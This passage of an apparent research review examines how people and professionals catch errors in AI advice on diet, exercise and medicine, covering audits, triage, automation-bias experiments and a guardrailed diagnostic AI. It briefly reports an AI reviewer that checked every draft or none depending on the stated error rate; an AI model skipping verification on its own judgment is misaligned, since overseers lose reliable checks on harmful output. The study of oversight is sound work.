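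*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Expertise made no reliable difference. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. Most of the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, so there is little evidence about errors as rare as one in a thousand. Participants were also looking at images or symbols, not reading advice.

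Immediate feedback after each decision made the shift larger. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from such feedback that there was nothing to find. A dietitian seldom learns whether a plan she approved was sound, so this effect may be weaker for her. But Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted borderline items without feedback and, as one category became rarer, counted more items as belonging to it. If reviewers treat "unbalanced meal" the same way, they would raise more false alarms as the tool improved, and the break-even error rate would rise.

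Another explanation is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering thoughts. Inattention is hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold by results alone, because a reviewer who stops paying attention and approves everything by default also raises fewer false alarms.

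Skipping the check can even be reasonable when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer in a setting where a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 10 hours, so checking saved time only if more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong. When the AI was told the true error rate, it nearly always checked either every draft or none, and it switched close to the break-even rate. An AI's behaviour is not evidence about people, but a dietitian's employer faces the same calculation. If one plan in a thousand is dangerous, a two-minute check that never fails is worth doing only if the harm from each dangerous plan outweighs 33 hours of the dietitian's time. That is surely true of a plan that puts someone in hospital, but not of an error that only makes the menu dull.

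Raising the hit rate for rare targets has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and that only inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback helped, though it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cancer images among real ones did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

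### Reading everything or reading what software selects

Triage can increase the number of errors caught by letting reviewers read fewer messages more carefully. Suppose a coaching service sends 60,000 messages a day, of which 60 are harmful. Staff who hurry through all of them with a hit rate of 0.5 catch 30 of the harmful ones. If software instead flags 90% of the harmful messages, and staff read the flagged ones carefully with a hit rate of 0.8, they catch about 43. If the software flags only half of the harmful messages, they catch 24. At these hit rates, triage catches more than hurried full review when the software flags more than 62.5% of the harmful messages.

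The software will also flag harmless messages. If it flags 2% of them, and the reviewers' false alarm and spoiling rates are the same as in the worked example, the arrangements compare as follows. All these figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Messages read per day | Harmful messages caught | Good messages made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of everything | 60,000 | 30 | about 600 |
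| Triage that flags 90% of harmful messages | about 1,250 | 43 | 12 |
| Triage that flags half of them | about 1,230 | 24 | 12 |

Hurried full review catches six more harmful messages than the weak filter but spoils almost 600 more good ones. After allowing for the tenth of caught messages that nobody corrects properly, hurried review is better only if a harmful message is more than about 100 times as bad as a spoiled one. That could well be true of advice to take potassium, but it is unlikely to be true of an overambitious step target.

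The better filter also makes harmful messages more common among those staff read, from one in 1,000 to one in 23. Evidence from visual search suggests that this should help staff notice them. A more cautious filter gives up some of this advantage. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* favours pill-checking software that flags too much, since a false alarm is a small disruption and a missed error can leave a patient with the wrong drug. But if the coaching service's filter flagged 95% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones, staff would read about 6,050 messages a day, with one harmful message in 106. If their hit rate fell to 0.7 as a result, they would catch 40 harmful messages a day instead of 43.

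A service can have staff review the cases its software flags and also some of those it doesn't. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated review with and without this second check for the American food-assistance programme, and counted how many jurisdictions would meet a target for payment errors. When the AI detected fewer errors, 17 met the target with AI-selected review alone and 25 with the combination. When it detected every error the simulation treated as detectable, 21 and 27 did. The combination was hurt more by staff failing to correct flagged cases than by the AI missing errors, because unflagged cases could still be reviewed but flagged ones were not checked again. A coaching service would have the same weakness if it treated every flagged message as settled once somebody had opened it.

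### What a random audit can measure

Many services prefer to check their filter with a random audit. This is a form of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns across many outputs to prevent future harm. It works well for common faults. If 5% of passed messages contain a wrong calorie figure, an auditor who reads 300 of them a day will see about 15 with that error.

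Harmful messages are so rare that a day's audit with none in it hardly distinguishes the good filter from the weak one. The good filter misses six a day among nearly 59,000 unflagged messages, so one appears in the audit about every 33 days. The weak filter misses 30 a day, so one appears every six or seven days. On any given day, the audit would contain no harmful message 97% of the time with the good filter and 86% with the weak one.

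When a sample contains no harmful messages, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3 divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. For 300 messages that is 1%, so a clean day is compatible with almost 590 missed harmful messages, nearly ten times as many as the service sends. Thirty consecutive clean days would lower the limit to about 20 a day. That would count against the weak filter, but a filter that misses six a day and one that misses 15 would both still fall within the limit. The calculation also assumes that the auditor overlooks nothing while searching for one message in 10,000. If the auditor catches only half of the harmful messages in the sample, the limit doubles to about 39 a day, and the weak filter falls within it again.

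Planting harmful messages measures the filter more directly. If a service plants 100 and the filter flags 90, the estimated detection rate is 90%, give or take about six points, but it applies only to the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. The service could also use its 300 readings on messages about salt to members with kidney disease, where a dangerous error is more likely, but this would leave out members whose kidney disease is undiagnosed.

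## Experiments in which members of the public decide with AI advice

People who ask a chatbot about food or exercise are usually the only ones checking its advice, so it matters how often they catch its errors. A few experiments have measured how often members of the public reject wrong advice about meals and exercise, and others have tested how well people use and judge AI answers to health questions. Most participants were online volunteers who decided about invented cases, with nothing at stake for their own health.

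### Advice about a plate of food

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 American adults to cut the carbohydrate in a series of meals. Participants saw a photograph of each meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. One ingredient in every meal had far more carbohydrate than the rest, so this choice had a clear right answer. Participants then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

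The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrate, which contained little. For example, with a plate of salmon, rice and broccoli, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could spot the omission by comparing the list with the photograph.

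Some participants worked without the AI. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of four replacements. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three designs used cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Depending on the design, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block and three wrong suggestions per block.

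| Design | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | AI's wrong ingredient accepted | Right ingredient over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Suggestion with explanation | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

This is good evidence of automation bias, because the participants had grounds to doubt the suggestion. They could see the photograph, and people without the AI found the right ingredient about half the time. When shown a wrong suggestion with an explanation, participants did no better than chance at picking the ingredient from the list. Cognitive forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy lost. The gain was smaller for the whole decision, which meant choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people did this in 18% of cases unaided, 3% with an explanation and 9% with cognitive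 forcing.

The table groups the two ordinary designs together and the three forcing designs together. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences between the designs within either group, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a 30-second wait works as well as answering first.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an ordinary explanation and 67% under forcing. The researchers did not report this comparison, and the gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, forcing increases the number of right answers only when the tool is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, forcing would avoid 19 more errors per 10,000 decisions but lose 495 more good suggestions. Each avoided error would have to be about 26 times as harmful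 as a lost suggestion to make up for that. Recommending a salt substitute to a kidney patient could easily be that much worse than missing a chance to cut some carbohydrate.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. An app would need to recognise those cases. If it could tell that a question about salt was risky, it could also ask whether the user has kidney disease, which would probably help more than delaying the advice.

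Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, far more often than the average participant did with any of the designs. Always following such a tool would be sensible for a person who cannot judge its suggestions.

### The designs people liked, and the people who gained

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, but those differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings might therefore pick one that leads users to miss more of the AI's errors.

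The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoyed effort more and from 9% to 26% among the rest. For the whole decision, however, people who enjoyed effort more improved from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% among the others could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing may widen the gap between people who already do well and people who don't. People who enjoyed effort more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated the two kinds about the same.

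This is an early result from one low-stakes task that took about 15 minutes. One suggestion in four was wrong, which is a very high error rate. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so users of a more reliable tool might catch a smaller share than these participants did.

### Whether people learn from the advice

A user who learned from each piece of advice would need the tool less and might notice its later mistakes. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether such learning happens. Participants saw two meals and said which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, one to measure what the participant already knew, one with help, and one to test whether they had learned the fact.

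In the first of three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, a simulated assistant gave a recommendation and an explanation. People made better decisions with this help but learned no more than people who saw only "Correct" or "Not quite" after answering. In another, participants answered before they saw the recommendation. This did not help them learn, though the researchers had expected it to. People did learn when the assistant gave only the explanation and left the decision to them, and repeating that experiment with 300 people produced the same result. The researchers think that people who already have an answer can act on it without working through the reasons. The assistant was always right, so the experiments could not test whether people who had learned more also caught more errors.

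In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tried to teach people while still giving them the AI's recommendation. They asked 628 American adults to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who did little exercise, enjoyed indoor group activities and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The best answer for her was pilates, according to a scoring model that the researchers had built from an exercise scientist's choices, but many people would choose resistance training.

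Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 questions in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The measure of learning was their score on the last five questions, adjusted for their score on the first five. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, and the language model GPT-4 generated the explanations.

| Condition | Score on the last five questions | Wrong suggestions followed |
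|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Suggestion with the reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Own answer first, then a contrast with the suggestion | 43% | 59% |

The ordinary explanation for Natalie listed everything in favour of pilates, including its gentle intensity and the option of doing it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation was shorter and covered only how pilates differed from resistance training, which might build more muscle but would do less for her flexibility. Participants who had been thinking of resistance training could learn from it what they had overlooked.

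Participants learned reliably more from the contrast with a likely human choice than from the ordinary explanation, but its advantage over the contrast with a random exercise was inconclusive. The researchers note that the two contrasts were hard to separate because even a random exercise from such a short list was a fairly reasonable choice. The gain was also small, as the difference between 47% and 39% is less than half a question out of five. Participants took the final test in the same session. People who were more willing to consider opposing views gained more from the contrast. All the comparisons with the group that had no AI may overstate the AI's benefit, because the researchers excluded people who scored close to chance only from the groups that had AI. The comparisons between kinds of explanation do not have this problem.

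### When the wrong advice sounds sensible

In the meal experiment, the forcing designs as a group, which included answering first, reduced overreliance. In the exercise experiment, people who answered first followed 59% of wrong suggestions, about the same as people who saw an ordinary explanation straight away. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the explanation these participants saw after answering was too persuasive, because it presented reasons against the answer they had just given.

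Another explanation is how the researchers chose the AI's errors. To make each wrong suggestion plausible, they used the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose. Some participants would therefore have picked it without any AI, and answering first could not protect them because they would have made the same mistake on their own. The 58% overstates the AI's influence because it includes these participants. A better measure is how often people chose the best exercise on those questions, which was 29% without the AI and 14% with it.

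Answering before seeing the AI's advice may still help people who start with a different view, since Berger and colleagues found that people usually kept their first judgment when the AI wrongly contradicted it. But the advice about the salt substitute is more like the plausible exercise. A woman who wants to eat less salt, and does not know that potassium matters to her, might well think of a low-sodium product herself, so asking for her idea first would give her no reason to reject the chatbot's suggestion.

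### When people have to describe the problem

Participants in the meal and exercise experiments received a complete question, but someone using a chatbot has to write the question and may leave out the most important fact. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, life and medical history and imagined being that patient. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Seven doctors wrote the ten scenarios or supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

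Participants used one of three chatbot models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now at least two years old.

When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

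The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants had not given them enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

Even more correct answers were lost between the chatbot's replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. Participants often had a correct answer on the screen and did not use it, so much of this failure was underreliance. The same person may trust a tool too much when it gives one firm recommendation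 and then fail to pick out the right advice when a chatbot offers several possibilities.

Small differences in a message could change the advice completely. Two people described to GPT-4o the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. That person received the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Some participants did correct a chatbot that had misinterpreted them, and one seems to have withheld a symptom to test its suggestions.

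Newer models would probably do better on the scenarios, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this would necessarily help users, because the models they tested could already produce most of the correct answers. A newer chatbot might still help if it asked better questions or gave a clearer recommendation, and the experiment cannot rule this out. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that technology companies are introducing products made specifically for health consultations. The companies would need to test these products with real people, because when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases.

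The experiment concerned new symptoms, whereas most questions about diet and exercise are less urgent. Its participants were also role-playing. A real patient can check how a pain feels, but may know less about their medical history than these participants, who had it in writing. The woman with kidney disease is in a worse position than someone who forgets to mention a symptom, because asking about salt does not remind her of her kidneys.

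### Trust in AI health and nutrition advice

People can also think more highly of a chatbot than their results with it justify. In Bean and colleagues' trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done no better.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers. A language model had generated the others, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same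 as the doctors'.

PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that the doctors had answered voluntarily on a forum and may not have been trying to write the best possible reply. More thorough replies might have scored higher, which weakens the comparison with doctors but does not explain why people thought well of inaccurate answers. Those ratings amount to automation bias only if the participants knew enough to doubt what they read. If they did not, the ratings show that a layperson cannot judge medical accuracy from how an answer reads.

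*Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) tested a label that might remind people to be careful with nutrition advice from AI. The 774 German adults in the study each received a short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks. For about half of them, a sentence directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Of the 383 people in this group, only 41.5% later said that the text had named a source, and 135 (35%) correctly said that the source was an AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice the label.

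The label made little difference to trust. Ratings averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the label and 5.38 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The fairly high trust in both groups was reasonable, because a nutrition scientist had checked that the texts were correct. But with no errors to spot, the experiment cannot show whether a label helps people to spot them. Online survey participants may also read less carefully than someone who wants to know what to eat.

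Participants also drafted a message passing the advice on to a friend. Of the 569 people who wrote one, only 17 mentioned AI. If the healthy husband asks the chatbot about the salt substitute and passes on its tip, the woman with kidney disease may therefore not know that a chatbot produced it, and she will not see any disclaimer the chatbot displayed.

### How far users can check advice alone

None of these experiments tested the errors that users are most able to catch. People know which foods they refuse to eat, what they can afford and whether their knee hurts after a walk. Participants who decide for a fictional retired woman, or about a photograph of somebody else's dinner, have no such knowledge. Users may therefore be an adequate check without other oversight when an error is soon obvious and easy to reverse, such as an overambitious step target for a healthy adult.

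If 100 people with advanced kidney disease were advised to use the salt substitute and rejected that advice as often as participants in the meal experiment rejected the AI's wrong ingredient, about 36 would avoid it, or 52 with cognitive forcing. Both estimates are probably too high, because the participants could see the missing ingredient in the photograph and had some practice with a tool that was often wrong. The kidney patients would have only a sensible-looking answer from a tool that is usually right.

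The tool would have to ask about kidney disease before recommending potassium, because neither cognitive forcing nor a general disclaimer would supply the missing fact. Even asking would not protect someone with undiagnosed disease.

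## Experiments in which professionals see wrong AI advice or approve AI drafts

Unlike most members of the public, a dietitian or doctor who checks a tool's advice has professional training, can usually open the patient's record, and does the checking as part of the job. Researchers have tested how much these advantages help by planting errors in advice that professionals consult while working on a case, and in drafts that they must approve before a patient reads them. Most of the experiments concern diagnosis, and most participants were doctors or nurses.

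### Trained doctors and flawed recommendations

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written vignettes. Each case came with a ChatGPT recommendation, which the doctors could consult or ignore, and they could also use ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

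Three doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and in 76.1% with flawed advice.

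These averages include three cases in which all the doctors had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were equally difficult, the planted errors reduced the share of correct diagnoses in the other three cases from about 90% to about 62%.

Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so. The loss among those who read the flawed recommendations was therefore probably larger than the average loss. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had it, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

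### Whether this is automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to this reading of the result, arguing that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. They say the content of the recommendations may have misled the doctors, and the same text from a respected colleague might have done as much damage. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the two groups' scores as stronger automation bias, which assumes that the gap arises because the advice came from AI and not because of its content.

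The gap is also hard to interpret because no group worked without advice. It combines the harm from the errors with the help that the second group missed when sound advice was replaced. If doctors working alone would have scored 62% on the three flawed cases, the errors did no harm and the whole gap comes from the missed help.

Correct advice may not have helped Qazi's doctors much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. If error-free advice helped Qazi's doctors as little, the errors explain most of the gap in Qazi's trial. But Qazi's doctors had a finished recommendation to read for each case, which may have been more useful than a chatbot they had to question. Sánchez calls results from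 trials that lack the necessary comparison "signals", which suggest a hypothesis but don't demonstrate it.

Testing two more groups of doctors on the same cases would settle the question. One group would receive no advice, and the other would receive the same wrong recommendations, attributed to a senior colleague. Suppose doctors were right in 75% of the flawed cases without advice, 60% with the colleague's advice and 50% with ChatGPT's. Wrong AI advice would then lower accuracy by 25 percentage points, of which 15 would be the ordinary effect of wrong information and 10 would come from the belief that a machine had produced it. If the colleague's advice and ChatGPT's lowered accuracy equally, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

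In a 2021 experiment with a similar design, Gaube and other researchers gave doctors diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate under both labels, which supports the objection. However, doctors may regard a fluent chatbot differently from the software they had in mind in 2021.

The dispute is partly about how to define automation bias. In the broad sense, people can show automation bias even if a machine misleads them no more than a colleague would. The doctors in Qazi's trial could see the details of each case, so the trial is reasonable evidence of automation bias in this sense, though the size of the bias is uncertain because there was no unaided group. It provides no evidence that doctors defer to machines more than to people.

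The remedy a service should choose depends on why professionals accept wrong AI advice. If they defer to the advice because it comes from a machine, teaching them how often the machine fails may help. If plausible wrong statements would mislead them from any source, they need independent information to check those statements against, such as the patient's potassium level.

### A traffic light beside the advice

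Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a nudge as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how people see a choice without restricting what they can choose. The 72 doctors, again trained in AI, worked on six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained serious planted errors. All the doctors could see the same recommendations, but only half saw the nudge.

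It combined ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown to remind doctors that it makes mistakes, with a coloured light rating the particular recommendation. The rating was based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. According to the registered plan, as listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light would be red if the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard safety warning would stay on the screen even when the light was green.

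Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu does not affect this comparison, because both groups could see the same errors and the nudge improved the doctors' answers whatever had misled them.

How it did so is less clear, because the score covers all six cases. Doctors may have gained by rejecting flawed advice after a warning, by trusting sound advice after reassurance, or both. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those rose by about 15 points. The coloured light both prompted doctors to think and gave them a second opinion from three models. A trial that showed some doctors only the accuracy figure would separate the effect of the reminder from that of the new information.

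The light can warn a reviewer only about errors that the three models detect. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, and the models may be better at spotting these than mistakes they would also make. If a drafting tool suggested the salt substitute and none of the three models had seen the patient's kidney diagnosis, all of them would probably approve and the light might be green. A dietitian who saw a green light would then have less reason to open the record. The light would be much more likely to turn red if the models had seen the diagnosis.

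The format of an explanation can also change how often professionals follow wrong advice. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade report on an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), radiologists did best when a language model's output showed step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the output listed alternative diagnoses, although doctors are used to that format.

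### Nurses who accepted half the errors, and dermatologists who relied on themselves

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Participants reported their own qualifications, which nobody verified. Each person read 21 short cases and accepted or rejected the AI's diagnosis and recommendation. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points.

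Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). Their trust in the wrong recommendations was about 0.8 points lower on the seven-point scale. As a group, they had some sense of which advice was bad but often accepted it anyway. Choudhury and colleagues caution that this does not mean individuals recognised an error and then approved it. Much of the lower trust may come from those who rejected the recommendations.

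Participants failed to record 50 decisions within a 45-second limit, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Excluding them changes the rates to 52% of wrong recommendations accepted and 13% of right ones rejected. The time limit applied to only one of the two sets of cases, and participants accepted almost the same share of wrong advice with the limit (51%) as without it (49%). This is weak evidence about time pressure because the two sets contained different cases.

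The participants' signal-detection sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0, better than the 0.4 from Berger and colleagues' datasets but well below the 1.9 of the reviewer in the worked example. If the participants corrected the errors they caught and spoiled the good outputs they flagged at the same rates as that reviewer, their review would reduce errors only if the tool's error rate was above about 7%.

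The task made errors easier to catch because most of the advice was wrong and participants got feedback after every case. But it may have been unfair, since nurses do not usually diagnose patients alone. The researchers did not measure how well participants would have done without the AI, and some may have had no grounds to doubt a wrong diagnosis. Consistent with this explanation, an exploratory analysis found that the gap in trust between right and wrong advice was wider among people with more than ten years' experience and narrower in cases participants found difficult.

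Küper and colleagues (2025) found much more independence among 223 dermatologists. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but relied little on the AI overall and mostly trusted themselves. They were classifying images in their own specialty, whereas the nurses were judging short descriptions of general complaints.

Wrong advice may have made the dermatologists less accurate than they would have been alone, even though they relied on it little. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes what is probably the same study, a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy below its starting level.

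### Experience, and who gives an opinion first

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which experience also made a difference. A professor in the department led the work, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its conclusions in plain language. With these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who have clinical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

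Even among the doctors, those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion deferred to it more, particularly when it came with an explanation. Columbia DBMI gives no figure for this effect, and more deference doesn't always mean more errors, since deferring to good advice helps. But the finding is consistent with the meal experiment, in which cognitive forcing reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions.

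An older experiment suggests that experience only partly protects professionals from wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez's review, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. These drops overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading.

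Sánchez also reports that readers were much less accurate when an AI system missed a cancer, so these tools can cause professionals to make omission errors too.

We can learn little about the overall value of a good tool from experiments with so many wrong suggestions. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. The rate of cancers appearing between screening rounds was no worse. Radiologists may have followed some of the system's errors in that trial too, but they still found more cancers with its support.

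### Approving drafted replies

Professionals who use a drafting tool almost always see its advice before forming their own view, because they start from the draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested how well doctors check such drafts. The researchers recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, such as a wrong fact or a harmful omission, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them.

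On average, each doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts, so about 53 of the 80 faulty replies would have reached patients with the error still in them. For each draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

This result is the closest to the dietitian's task, because she would also read a fluent, mostly correct text with an error that she can find only by comparing it with other facts. But doctors who knew the patients might notice an omission that they overlooked in a simulation.

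The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote the 18 replies themselves. Doctors also forget warnings when no AI is involved, so some of the omissions might have occurred anyway. This explanation is less convincing for errors of fact, because a doctor who might forget to mention potassium in her own reply would still rarely recommend it to a kidney patient unprompted.

Many clinicians edit AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used relatively few drafts, and almost all drafts needed editing before sending. But an edit is weak evidence that someone has checked the advice. A dietitian can shorten a draft and add a friendly greeting without comparing the advice with the patient's record.

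Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) adds that the drafts often missed clinical context, which a reviewer must then supply. A service that introduces drafts to save time therefore has a conflict of interest, because it saves the most time when staff check the drafts least.

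### Withholding advice until a doctor approves it

In a different arrangement, an AI talks to the patient but must not give individual advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Google, g-AMIE ("guardrailed" Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), and describe it in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They define individual advice as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. Recommendations include lifestyle changes as well as medicines, tests and referrals, so the rule covers advice on diet and exercise.

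A consultation has five steps:

1. *Taking the history.* The system asks the patient about the main complaint, other symptoms and relevant personal history. It updates a summary before each reply and uses this to decide what to ask next.
2. *Testing explanations.* When it has enough information, it forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks questions that help to distinguish between them.
3. *Closing the conversation.* It summarises what the patient has said. The patient can correct the summary, add to it and ask final questions.
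4. *Writing the note.* It drafts a medical note in four parts, covering the patient's account, measurable findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient about the proposed diagnosis and next steps.
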